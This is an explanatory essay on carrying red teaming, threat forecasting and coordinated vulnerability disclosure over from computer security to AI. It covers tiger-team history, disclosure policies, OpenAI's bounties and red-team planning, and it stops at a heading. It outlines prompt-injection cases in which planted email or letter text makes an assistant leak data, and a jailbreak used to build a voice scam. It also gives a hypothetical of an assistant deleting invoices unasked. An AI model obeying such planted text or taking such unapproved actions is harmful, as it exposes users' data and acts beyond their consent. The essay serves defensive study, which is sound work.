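# Lessons from computer security for AI: red teaming, threat forecasting and vulnerability disclosure

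## Three security practices and the proposal to apply them to AI

Red teaming, threat forecasting and coordinated vulnerability disclosure are practices from computer security, the field of protecting computers and the information on them from misuse. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before adversaries do. Threat forecasting means trying to predict which attacks will become possible or attractive in the coming years, so that defenders can prepare. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time or after a deadline.

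*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed applying these practices to AI. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a security firm and the AI company OpenAI, among other places. How well the proposal works depends on how closely AI systems resemble the software for which security specialists developed the practices.

### One bug from discovery to publication

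To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company sells a booking program to medical clinics, and each clinic runs it on its own server. Patients log in to see their appointments and letters. The page that displays a letter never checks whose letter it is, so any patient with a login can read everyone else's.

That missing check is a vulnerability, a condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy. This is true even if the company never wrote down a rule against patients reading each other's letters, because *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) counts implicit policies as well as explicit ones.

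How much the vulnerability matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and resources, and why. Here an attacker needs only a patient's login and a browser, and might be a relative or an employer who wants to know one person's diagnosis. Designers often get the threat model wrong. Householder and colleagues single out makers of internet-connected devices, many of whom drastically underestimate how hostile their products' surroundings will be.

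A patient who is also a security researcher suspects the fault. She gets a trial copy of the program, sets up two imaginary patients and reads one's letter from the other's account. She now has an exploit, which is a working way to use the vulnerability, and she found it without reading any real patient's letters. If someone had already used the fault against a clinic, that would be an incident, which is an actual event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation, and everyone involved would have reason to move faster.

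She writes to the company in private, which begins the embargo, the period in which a reported flaw stays confidential. In the CERT guide's terms, she is both finder and reporter, the company is the vendor, and the clinics are deployers, since they have to install whatever repair the company makes. She may earn some money if the company runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid flaw reports. If the company doesn't reply, she can go to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and affected vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. A coordinator also helps when several companies' products contain the faulty code, when the parties disagree, or when the reporter has never reported a flaw before.

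The company's engineers first reproduce the fault, because a reporter can overestimate or underestimate what it allows. They then decide how urgent it is, write a patch (a change to the program that removes the vulnerability) and test it. In the meantime, a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one software vulnerability, gives everyone a shared name for the fault. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish a record for each, ideally when the vulnerability first becomes public. According to NIST, the US standards agency, these organisations can reserve a number ahead of time so that the company and the researcher can put it in their drafts.

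On the agreed date, the company releases the patch with a notice to its customers, the researcher publishes her account, and the CVE record becomes public. People in the field have argued for years about how long an embargo should last. After publication, each clinic stays exposed until it installs the patch, and attackers can now read where the weakness is. Householder and colleagues describe the process as one in which each participant keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

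### From tiger teams to CERT/CC

Security specialists developed these practices over roughly two decades, beginning with the US military's worries about time-sharing. Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) trace this history in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Once different users' programs and data shared the same memory, one user might read material he wasn't cleared to see. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran penetration studies for the government, in which it tried to get around the controls of early time-sharing systems. At a conference in April 1967, Willis Ware of RAND presented a diagram of the places where such a system could leak, including hidden entrances in the software and electromagnetic emissions from the hardware. Bernard Peters of the National Security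 Agency told the same session that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. Misa notes in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* that practitioners and historians widely date the field from that session and from the report Ware's task force delivered in 1970.

Ware's task force, which the Defense Science Board set up in October 1967, carried out an early organised threat assessment. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought it had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned a second study under the consultant James Anderson. The Anderson panel, which finished in October 1972, found that "tiger teams", the period's name for authorised break-in teams, had succeeded every time they tried to get past an existing system's controls. Because no system could safely hold material at several levels of secrecy, the Air Force was losing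 an estimated $100 million a year through inefficiency, and the panel asked for an $8 million research programme. The panel also forecast that the danger would grow as potential enemies noticed how attractive the Air Force's data was and how easy it was to reach.

Schell then took part in a break-in himself, on Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security a primary goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to run it in the Pentagon for users with different clearances. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined to work on improvements because it considered Multics already secure enough. The Air Force had the two of them attack the system to produce evidence that it was not.

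They found vulnerabilities in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. Their seven tasks took at most 257 hours of labour and $1,560 of computer time. Finding the vulnerabilities took 73 of those hours, including 60 for a single hardware flaw and two for all three software vulnerabilities. Turning the discoveries into convenient tools took 146 hours, more than half of the total. Karger and Schell estimated that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming on Multics. They rehearsed on a machine in Rome, New York, before trying anything on the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but still crashed the MIT machine twice through typing errors. Red teams today work under rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what testers may touch and do, partly to contain such accidents.

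The evaluation made a persuasive case for improvements, which Honeywell built, and the enhanced Multics earned a high government security rating in 1985. But the evaluation was a limited measure of how secure Multics was. Karger and Schell (1974) wrote in *Multics Security Evaluation* that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. They had stopped looking after finding one vulnerability in each area and had no doubt that others remained.

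The same report contains an early argument about disclosure. Managers of penetrated systems were very reluctant to release the details, and Karger and Schell thought this secrecy did nothing to deter a sophisticated attacker and slowed the exchange of ideas that might lead to a remedy. They also expected professional attackers to turn to malicious software, slipped into programs before customers received them. To show that this was possible, they planted a harmless hidden entrance in Multics, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. An audit at another customer's site found the entrance about a year after the report came out. In 2002, Karger and Schell judged that all the kinds of malicious software they had predicted had appeared. This judgment calls for some caution because they were assessing their own forecasts. The planted entrance is better evidence because it showed in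 practice that the attack they feared would succeed.

Confidential reporting gained a permanent institution only after an emergency. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program named after the graduate student who wrote it, began to clog the research networks that preceded today's internet. By the next day, according to Communications of the ACM, a warning message from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, led the response for 72 hours, helping groups at several universities to check and circulate one another's repairs. They then recommended a standing team, and CERT was founded on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced the team that December and gave it the job of identifying and repairing vulnerabilities as well as answering emergencies, arguing that no single organisation could keep enough expertise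 in-house. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later said the idea was to create a place where institutions could safely share information that they might not want to make public. The centre eventually set up fast, secure channels to about 800 software developers.

### How an AI model differs from a program

Someone who reports a fault in an AI model cannot count on three things that were true of the fault in the booking program. The booking program's fault had a definite location, where one programmer had left out a check and another could add it. Anyone who repeated the researcher's steps would get the same result. Each clinic could also tell from its version number whether it had the repair.

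A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that together turn an input into an output. Developers choose the network's structure and a way of scoring its outputs, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters over many examples until the scores improve. The models behind chat assistants are language models, which take in text and produce more text piece by piece. Nobody writes a model's behaviour down as rules, so when a language model gives a harmful answer, there is usually no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The developer can train the model further, but the parameters that produce the harmful answer also serve other purposes. More training may fix the answer for one wording of the request but not another, or change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

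Outputs also vary between runs. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer it fully on the next. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of answering a request it usually refuses, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends the request 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one answer. An engineer who tries a reported flaw once and fails to reproduce it therefore has little evidence that the flaw is absent.

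Conventional software and language models also differ in how they receive instructions. In the booking program, a patient's name is data, and a careful programmer can make sure the computer never treats it as a command. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any document it has to work on as a single stream of text. Developers can train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that may be strong or weak, and no barrier in the network enforces it.

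People usually use a model through a system, meaning the product around it, with its tools, filters and permissions. Suppose the booking company adds an assistant, built on another firm's language model, that answers messages and can look up letters. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, a patient could word a message so that the model gives advice its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material a model reads to turn the model against its user or operator. An outsider might plant instructions in a referral letter that make the assistant disclose another patient's details when a receptionist asks for a summary.

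The distinction between model and system affects who can make a repair. The booking company cannot retrain another firm's model, but it can limit the assistant to one patient's letters at a time. The planted instructions then do much less harm, even if the model still follows them. This limit is an ordinary software repair, like adding the missing check.

Repairs to the model itself reach users at very different speeds. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so old copies stay in use whatever the developer does. The speed of software repairs varies in the same way. Householder and colleagues contrast online services, whose owners can fix most customers' copies quickly, with embedded devices that may need physical replacement.

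### What the 2018 report proposed

Assistants like the clinic's were not in general use when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The AI vulnerabilities they discussed were mainly adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies them, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. They also noted that machine-learning software has ordinary bugs. Their report came out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and used scenarios to illustrate its subject, malicious uses of AI that were already possible or plausible within five years.

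They made four recommendations. The third was that the AI community should identify best practices in fields, such as computer security, that have more mature methods for handling dual-use technology (technology that can be used as easily for harm as for good), and import them "where applicable". The details are in Priority Research Area 1, "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community". The authors gave three reasons to consider computer security. Automation was putting more machinery under digital control, so a hacker could do more to a modern car than to one from twenty years before. A successful attack on an AI system could expose the trained model itself. Attackers who used AI could aim sophisticated attacks at far more people.

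The authors backed red teaming more strongly than the other two practices. They wrote that workshop participants considered it "clearly valuable" to introduce, and that AI developers should prioritize using it extensively, above all in critical systems. They also wanted it to cover "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities. In the same list, they raised confidential reporting and forecasting as questions. Their support for red teaming was based on expert judgement, not a trial. In the report's Appendix B, which collects questions for further research, they acknowledged that systematic testing of real AI systems against attack "has only just begun".

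Appendix B also leaves open who should carry out red teaming exercises, what would induce them to do so, and what skills an attacker on an AI system needs. It does not settle how organisations could share what they learn without handing methods to attackers, or whether red teaming can detect most serious vulnerabilities when an AI system may offer too many ways in. Karger and Schell had answered part of this last question in 1974, when they concluded that no exercise can establish that no vulnerabilities remain. Their result does not indicate how many remain, but there is reason to expect many in a system that accepts any text or image.

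On forecasting, Brundage and colleagues asked whether defenders could prepare better if well-meaning researchers tried to predict how advances in AI would strengthen cyberattacks, and if someone tracked the progress and spread of AI more rigorously. Appendix B has no section on forecasting. The closest it comes is a passage on monitoring the world's computing hardware, which they thought might help to predict misuse. OpenAI described forecasting more confidently in its summary of the report. It listed "investing in tech forecasting to spot threats before they arrive", along with red teaming and confidential reporting, among the practices that the security community had already developed and that AI researchers should consider adopting. The forecasts of the Anderson panel and of Karger and Schell give that description some support, but they were by-products of other work. Neither came with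 a method that an AI developer could copy, whereas a developer could copy a reporting procedure from CERT/CC.

Priority Research Area 1 also included proposals for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has certain properties), tools for testing AI systems for common security problems, and security features built into AI hardware.

The questions on confidential reporting are the most detailed. Brundage and colleagues used the older name, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* equates this with coordinated disclosure and prefers the newer term, because "responsible" draws attention to who is good and who is bad. Brundage and colleagues asked whether the software norm would extend to AI, whom a finder should notify, and how much notice to give before publication. They asked what the equivalent of a patch would be, since a defence may reduce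 accuracy or require more computing power. They also asked whether vendors would offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, and whether governments or charities might pay where no vendor would, as with free machine-learning software that no company owns.

One of their questions is whether private notice of another vulnerability might be unnecessary if everyone should presume that AI systems are vulnerable until proven otherwise. The argument for this has some force for weaknesses that all models of a kind share, because the general weakness is already public and no vendor has a complete repair to prepare. It is much weaker for the clinic's assistant, because a private warning would give the company time to narrow the assistant's permissions before strangers learned what it could disclose. A reporting procedure would have to distinguish these cases. Brundage and colleagues suggested that it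 might cover "security vulnerabilities, potential adversarial inputs, and other types of exploits", but did not say which unwanted model behaviours these categories include.

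## Deciding what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A red team needs to know which results would count as a successful attack, and a company that receives a report needs to know whether to accept it. Both decisions require a policy on how the system should behave. The clinic's rule about patients' letters was too obvious to need writing down, but few rules for an AI product are that obvious. A chat assistant may invent a fact, insult a user or favour one group of people over another, and reasonable people disagree about which of these its maker should have to fix. Brundage and colleagues left the question open in 2018. Companies have since had to answer it, at least for themselves, when writing rules for outside testers of their AI products.

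### Why researchers widened "vulnerability" to "flaw"

The CVE Program counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it and doing so harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, these mean that the wrong people cannot read the data, that they cannot alter it, and that the system keeps working. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, pointed out that many serious reports of bias do not fit this definition. For example, a model that screens job applications can mark women down without an attacker, a data leak, tampering or a crash.

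Cattell and colleagues proposed the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour that lies outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is what the model is for, including how well it should perform. The scope sets the limits of its use and lists known weaknesses that the developer does not expect to fix soon. The developer would publish both in a model card, a standard document that describes a model. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. They contrast Llama 2, which has an extensive card, with a Mistral model that other developers were meant to adapt and build into larger systems. The Mistral model's card is so sparse that someone reporting a flaw would have little to measure the model against.

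They tied flaws to intent partly because everyone expects models to make mistakes. A spam filter, for example, will miss some spam, so a user who reports one missed message tells the developer very little. Even thousands of missed messages may call for no more than an update to the training data. A report of an easy way to get messages past the filter is far more useful, because the developer may have to change how the product works. Some mistakes are unacceptable even once, but for those that matter only when they happen too often, a reporter has to show, from a fair sample, that the error rate is worse than the developer promised.

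This approach is weak because the developer writes the card and can word it so that problems don't count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues suggested an independent panel to hear appeals from reporters, and a clause that brings any common use of a general-purpose model into scope, even one the developer never planned for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, went further and dropped the requirement that the behaviour be unexpected. Its definition closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but covers policies on safety and other undesirable effects as well as security.

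A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. This includes every vulnerability, as well as problems that are not vulnerabilities, such as bias in a hiring model.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words but note that safety engineers use "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability". In practice, people tend to say "vulnerability" when they have an attacker in mind and "hazard" when harm could happen without anyone trying to cause it.

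In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has tried to standardise these terms, uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Other bodies define incidents differently. CERT/CC includes attempted violations of a security policy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened.

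These differences affect how many incidents are counted. Suppose an outsider plants instructions that lead an email assistant to draft a message disclosing a bank statement, and the user notices and deletes the draft. CERT/CC would call this an incident, and it could qualify for the AI Incident Database. The OECD would call it a hazard, and it would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition. A company has to choose one definition before it can learn anything from its incident figures.

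### A policy for an email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises messages, ranks them by importance and drafts replies. It can also send, move and delete messages. Before anyone tests it, the company writes a four-part policy.

The policy begins with the assets, the things worth protecting. These include the contents of the mailbox and the customer's reputation, since the assistant can write to anyone in the customer's name. The company also includes the interests of people who write to the customer or receive the customer's messages, although they never agreed to deal with an AI system.

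The company then lists possible attackers. It worries most about strangers, because anyone who knows a customer's address can put text in front of the assistant just by sending an email. A customer might also try to reach another customer's mail or get the assistant's help with a fraud. The company leaves out a thief who already has a customer's password, because that thief can read the mail without the assistant.

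The third part lists the forbidden outcomes. The assistant must not:

- disclose a customer's mail to anyone the customer has not chosen;
- send or delete a message without the customer's approval;
- write a message meant to defraud its recipient;
- rank a message lower because of the sex or ethnicity that the sender's name suggests.

Each entry describes a result and leaves out the technique behind it, so the list still applies when someone invents a new technique.

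Finally, the company decides which errors to tolerate. It accepts clumsy wording, and it accepts a wrong minor detail, such as the time of a lunch, in up to 2 of every 100 summaries. It tolerates no disclosure, unapproved action or fraud. For the ranking, it has to set an allowed difference between the average ranks of two groups, because they will almost never match exactly.

These limits determine what evidence a report needs. A customer who collects five wrong summaries over a year shows only that errors occur, which the company already knew. If a tester draws 500 summaries at random and finds a wrong detail in 30, where the limit allows 10, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company has a flaw to repair.

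The company can now classify five behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the policy says about it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger plants instructions in an email, and the assistant sends the stranger a bank statement from the inbox | Forbidden: disclosure, and sending without approval | Flaw and vulnerability |
| A customer words a request so that the assistant writes a scam letter | Forbidden: fraud | Flaw; people disagree on whether it is also a vulnerability |
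| The assistant ranks messages lower when the sender's name suggests a particular ethnicity | Forbidden beyond the margin | Flaw and hazard, if the difference exceeds the margin |
| A summary gives the wrong time for a lunch | Tolerated up to 2 in 100 | Not a flaw by itself |
| A customer asks the assistant to tidy the inbox, and it deletes a year's invoices without asking | Forbidden: deletion without approval | Flaw and hazard |

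The deletion reveals the same flaw whether the invoices belonged to a real customer or a tester made them up and put them in a fake mailbox, but it is an incident only in the first case.

The company will have to revise the policy as people find new uses for the product. For example, customers might start relying on it to summarize letters from their doctors, where a wrong dose would be a serious error. Under the common-use clause that Cattell and colleagues proposed, the company would have to cover medical letters once enough customers used the assistant for them, even if it had sold the product for office mail.

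### Whether AI vulnerabilities are special

Security specialists disagree about the scam letter because they hold two views of what makes something an AI vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe both in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. On one view, AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, along with generative abilities that older threat models did not cover. A company that accepts this view needs a separate policy for them. On the other view, only the outcome matters. Attackers have long used SQL injection, typing database commands into a form to make a website leak data. If an attacker gets the same data through prompt injection, the company has the same kind of vulnerability, and its existing policy should cover it.

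The leaked bank statement supports the outcome view. A stranger has data he should not have, and the customer's loss is the same whatever the cause, so the company has good reason to treat the report as urgently as any other leak. The learned-rules view is more helpful for repair. A programmer can fix an SQL injection in the code, but retraining the email assistant may miss other wordings, so it, like the clinic's assistant, also needs limits on what it can send and to whom.

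The scam letter is harder to classify. The customer has not read anyone's data or damaged the service, so on a strict outcome view there is no vulnerability. Google similarly rejects jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues compare the model to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison works well for insults, but it is less convincing when the model supplies something the user could not have produced, such as a fluent letter in a language he doesn't speak, and it fails for dangerous technical knowledge. In those cases the harm falls on people outside the session. On the learned-rules view, the jailbreak is a vulnerability because the customer has exploited a gap in the model's learned refusals. But a prompt that gets the model to swear would also count, so this view cannot separate serious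 jailbreaks from trivial ones.

Neither view covers the biased ranking, because nobody exploits anything and confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact. Yet the assistant has broken the company's policy. The best course is to keep the outcome view's method and add to its list of outcomes. The company decides whether a behaviour counts as a flaw by asking which of its rules the behaviour broke, and those rules cover fraud and fairness as well as security. The behaviour's origin in learned rules matters later, when engineers try to reproduce and repair it.

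Some cases are still hard, because people can also disagree about outcomes. Cattell and colleagues describe two early findings in security products that used machine learning. A Proofpoint product's classification scores could help an attacker build a copy of its model, and this finding received a CVE identifier. CERT/CC published a note on the other finding, a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector, but it never received an identifier.

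### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues also checked whether 264 AI vendors had a disclosure policy. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, and counted each company once. They searched for policies on bug bounty platforms, in standard security-contact files, on the web and on each vendor's own site. The sample includes the largest AI companies, but the results may not hold for small firms that add someone else's model to a niche product.

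The search found documents from 168 of the 264 vendors, though some were little more than an email address. The other 96 (36 per cent) had no reporting channel, and the paper describes them as having no established policy. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, which is 18 per cent of all 264, or 29 per cent of the 168 with any document.

The researchers divided the relevant text of these 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce). One researcher then coded the rest.

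The acceptance rates are based on only 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI vulnerability in the policies, of which 94 were acceptances and 46 were exclusions. Each rate is the share of acceptances among the mentions of one kind, not a share of the 264 vendors.

| Kind of problem | Mentions that accept it | Mentions that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
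| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In places the paper gives 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, but its own counts yield the figures in the table. The percentages need careful reading in any case because they are based on so few vendors. If one more vendor had accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, the acceptance rate would have doubled. The 27 per cent for jailbreaking represents three vendors, or about 1 per cent of the full sample.

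Vendors' decisions generally fit the outcome view. They nearly always accept problems that their policies describe as broken security goals, and often refuse those described as jailbreaks or bad content. Their most common reasons for refusing were that the report showed too little impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Only two said they could not patch the problem. Bounty prices also fit this view. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

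Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. They called 46 (17 per cent) proactive because these vendors say how to report AI problems. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain their criteria. Another 29 add AI products or vulnerabilities to their existing lists, and eight send AI reports to an unpaid side channel. The 115 silent vendors (44 per cent) have a policy or contact that doesn't address AI. A silent vendor may still act on AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt injection although its policy doesn't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39 per cent) are labelled "restrictive", which is somewhat misleading because only seven of them refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind.

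For the same reason, the study is weak evidence of what most vendors believe. Because 82 per cent of the vendors studied have no AI-specific rules, Piao and colleagues infer that most hold the outcome view. But 96 of those 216 vendors have no channel at all and may never have considered the question.

The last part of the study compares the policies with real events and academic research. The researchers linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of these incidents and misinformation another 15 per cent, yet only about 5 per cent of vendors accept reports of such problems. Academic research matched the policies more closely. More than half of the papers sampled from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (260 papers according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section) dealt with attacks on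 models, such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction. Vendors' policies tended to lag behind the research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to say clearly that they accepted reports of such attacks in 2023.

The mismatch between policies and incidents is probably smaller than it looks in these figures. The database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed. Security conferences attract technical papers, while much of the research on discrimination appears elsewhere.

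### How OpenAI drew the line in 2026

In the study, OpenAI is one of the eight vendors with an unpaid side channel. This changed on 25 March 2026, when the company announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

Much of the scope concerns agents, AI products that take actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if they work at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning, and ways to get round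 account bans or controls on automated use. OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty handles reports of ways to reach data or features without permission.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The programme's rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, suggest a broader reason for this exclusion, because they require a valid report to identify a problem that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm and that OpenAI could address through clear steps. The company wants to reward bug fixes and says it cannot pay for "general product improvements". It may still reward an unlisted flaw if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy.

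Under these rules, the email assistant's leaked bank statement would qualify. The scam letter would not, and neither would the biased ranking, which involves no attacker and can't be repaired with a short list of steps. It is uncertain whether the deleted invoices would qualify, because the announcement covers harmful actions by agents but the rules require a problem that an attacker could abuse, and no attacker was involved in this case.

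OpenAI handles its most serious jailbreaks in private campaigns. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply for a chance to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and offered $25,000 for the first complete success. That July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. These campaigns avoid the vagueness of "jailbreak" by defining the forbidden outcome in advance, so both sides can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

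Companies have good reasons to leave other jailbreaks out of public bounties. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI argued that problems with model behaviour suit bounties poorly because nobody can fix them directly, one at a time. If a company pays for one wording and trains the model to refuse it, the next reporter may need only a different wording. Many jailbreaks also produce only information that anyone could find with a search engine, and staff who sort through hundreds of them have less time for reports of hijacked agents. When a jailbreak does produce dangerous information, the company has reason to limit who sees the prompt.

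However, how hard a flaw is to repair has no bearing on how much harm it can do. A jailbreak that reliably produces convincing scam letters could harm many people, and it is more serious if the developer cannot fully fix it. The exclusion also leaves out flaws that fall between rude language and biological weapons in severity, unless the case-by-case clause or a future private campaign covers them. People who find such flaws have little to gain from keeping them confidential. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks already end up on social media, which they attribute partly to confusing reporting channels. Reports of these jailbreaks would not appear in the public catalogue either, because OpenAI (2025) rules out CVE identifiers for jailbreaks and hallucinations.

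The security programme also offers a much higher top reward than the safety programme. SecurityWeek put the top safety reward at $7,500. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the security programme now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding before bonuses. A skilled tester who can work on either kind of problem therefore has a strong reason to choose security.

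The objections are strongest if a company refuses to accept any reports of jailbreaks, and much weaker if it accepts them but doesn't pay for each one. OpenAI encourages people to report safety problems through other channels, and Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such reports even where they offer no reward. The email company could likewise accept and count every report about scam letters, but pay only for a single prompt that gets its AI to comply with a fixed set of fraud requests.

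## Planning a red team exercise

Unlike a bug bounty, which takes whatever reports outsiders choose to send, a red team exercise lets the company pick the target, the attackers and the dates. These choices largely determine what the attackers can find. If the email company hires two linguists to spend a week provoking its assistant into rudeness, it will learn about rudeness but not about whether the assistant leaks bank statements.

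Cyber red teams, which attack conventional computer systems, make most of these choices before they start probing the target. During a stage called pre-engagement, the team and the system's owner agree on the goals, the limits and the adversary to imitate. The team then gathers information, scans the system for ways in, works out which weaknesses it could use, exploits them and reports how far it got.

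Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning or vulnerability analysis, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do, since an academic who studies one kind of attack has no client to agree limits with beforehand. Still, Sinha and colleagues name four things that AI teams could adopt instead of inventing: formal rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, coordinated disclosure, and mature tools for repeating or enlarging an exercise.

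Some researchers would rather keep AI and computer security separate, because they consider AI fundamentally different from other software and worry that borrowed procedures will impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. That is a good answer for the leaked bank statement, but it is of little help with the biased ranking, where there is no attacker to imitate.

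### Choosing the question and the adversary

A useful question for a red team exercise could be answered either way, and someone's decision depends on the answer. "Is the assistant safe?" meets neither condition. "Can a stranger who knows only a customer's email address get mail out of the customer's inbox?" is better, because the company would delay its launch if the answer were yes.

Microsoft's AI red team decides what to test by starting from the harm a system could cause. The team dates from 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to ask what the system can do and where people will use it, then to list what could go wrong and work back to the attacks that could cause it. The same language model poses far more risk when it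 summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. A small model may also lack an ability that an attack depends on, in which case testing for that attack wastes time. Teams that start from the attacks are more likely to end up with some that would harm nobody.

The Microsoft team describes every attack in terms of the system, the actor, the tactics, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact. The table shows two of the team's examples broken down this way.

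| Part of the scheme | Hostile email | Automated scam |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | A leading language model |
| Actor | A scammer who writes to the user | A scammer who uses the model |
| Tactics | Prompt injection | Gaining access to the model, then a jailbreak |
| Weakness | Language models often fail to separate instructions from data | Too little safety training |
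| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer | Lost money or a stolen identity |

The hostile email is hypothetical, but the team carried out the second operation. It jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software to build a system that could hold a spoken conversation and try to talk someone into a scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept and report no count of people deceived, so the impact in the table is a prediction. They use the case to explain why red teaming differs from benchmarking, or scoring a model on a fixed set of tests. A benchmark covers harms that somebody has already defined, and the team was still working out what harm a more persuasive model could do.

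The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident, such as a customer who asks for a tidy inbox and loses a year's invoices. For hostile actors, planners need to set limits on time, money and skill. If the email company hasn't decided whether it is worried about a nosy relative or a criminal gang, it can't tell whether to worry about an attack that took its testers 300 hours to develop.

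### Testing the model or the whole system

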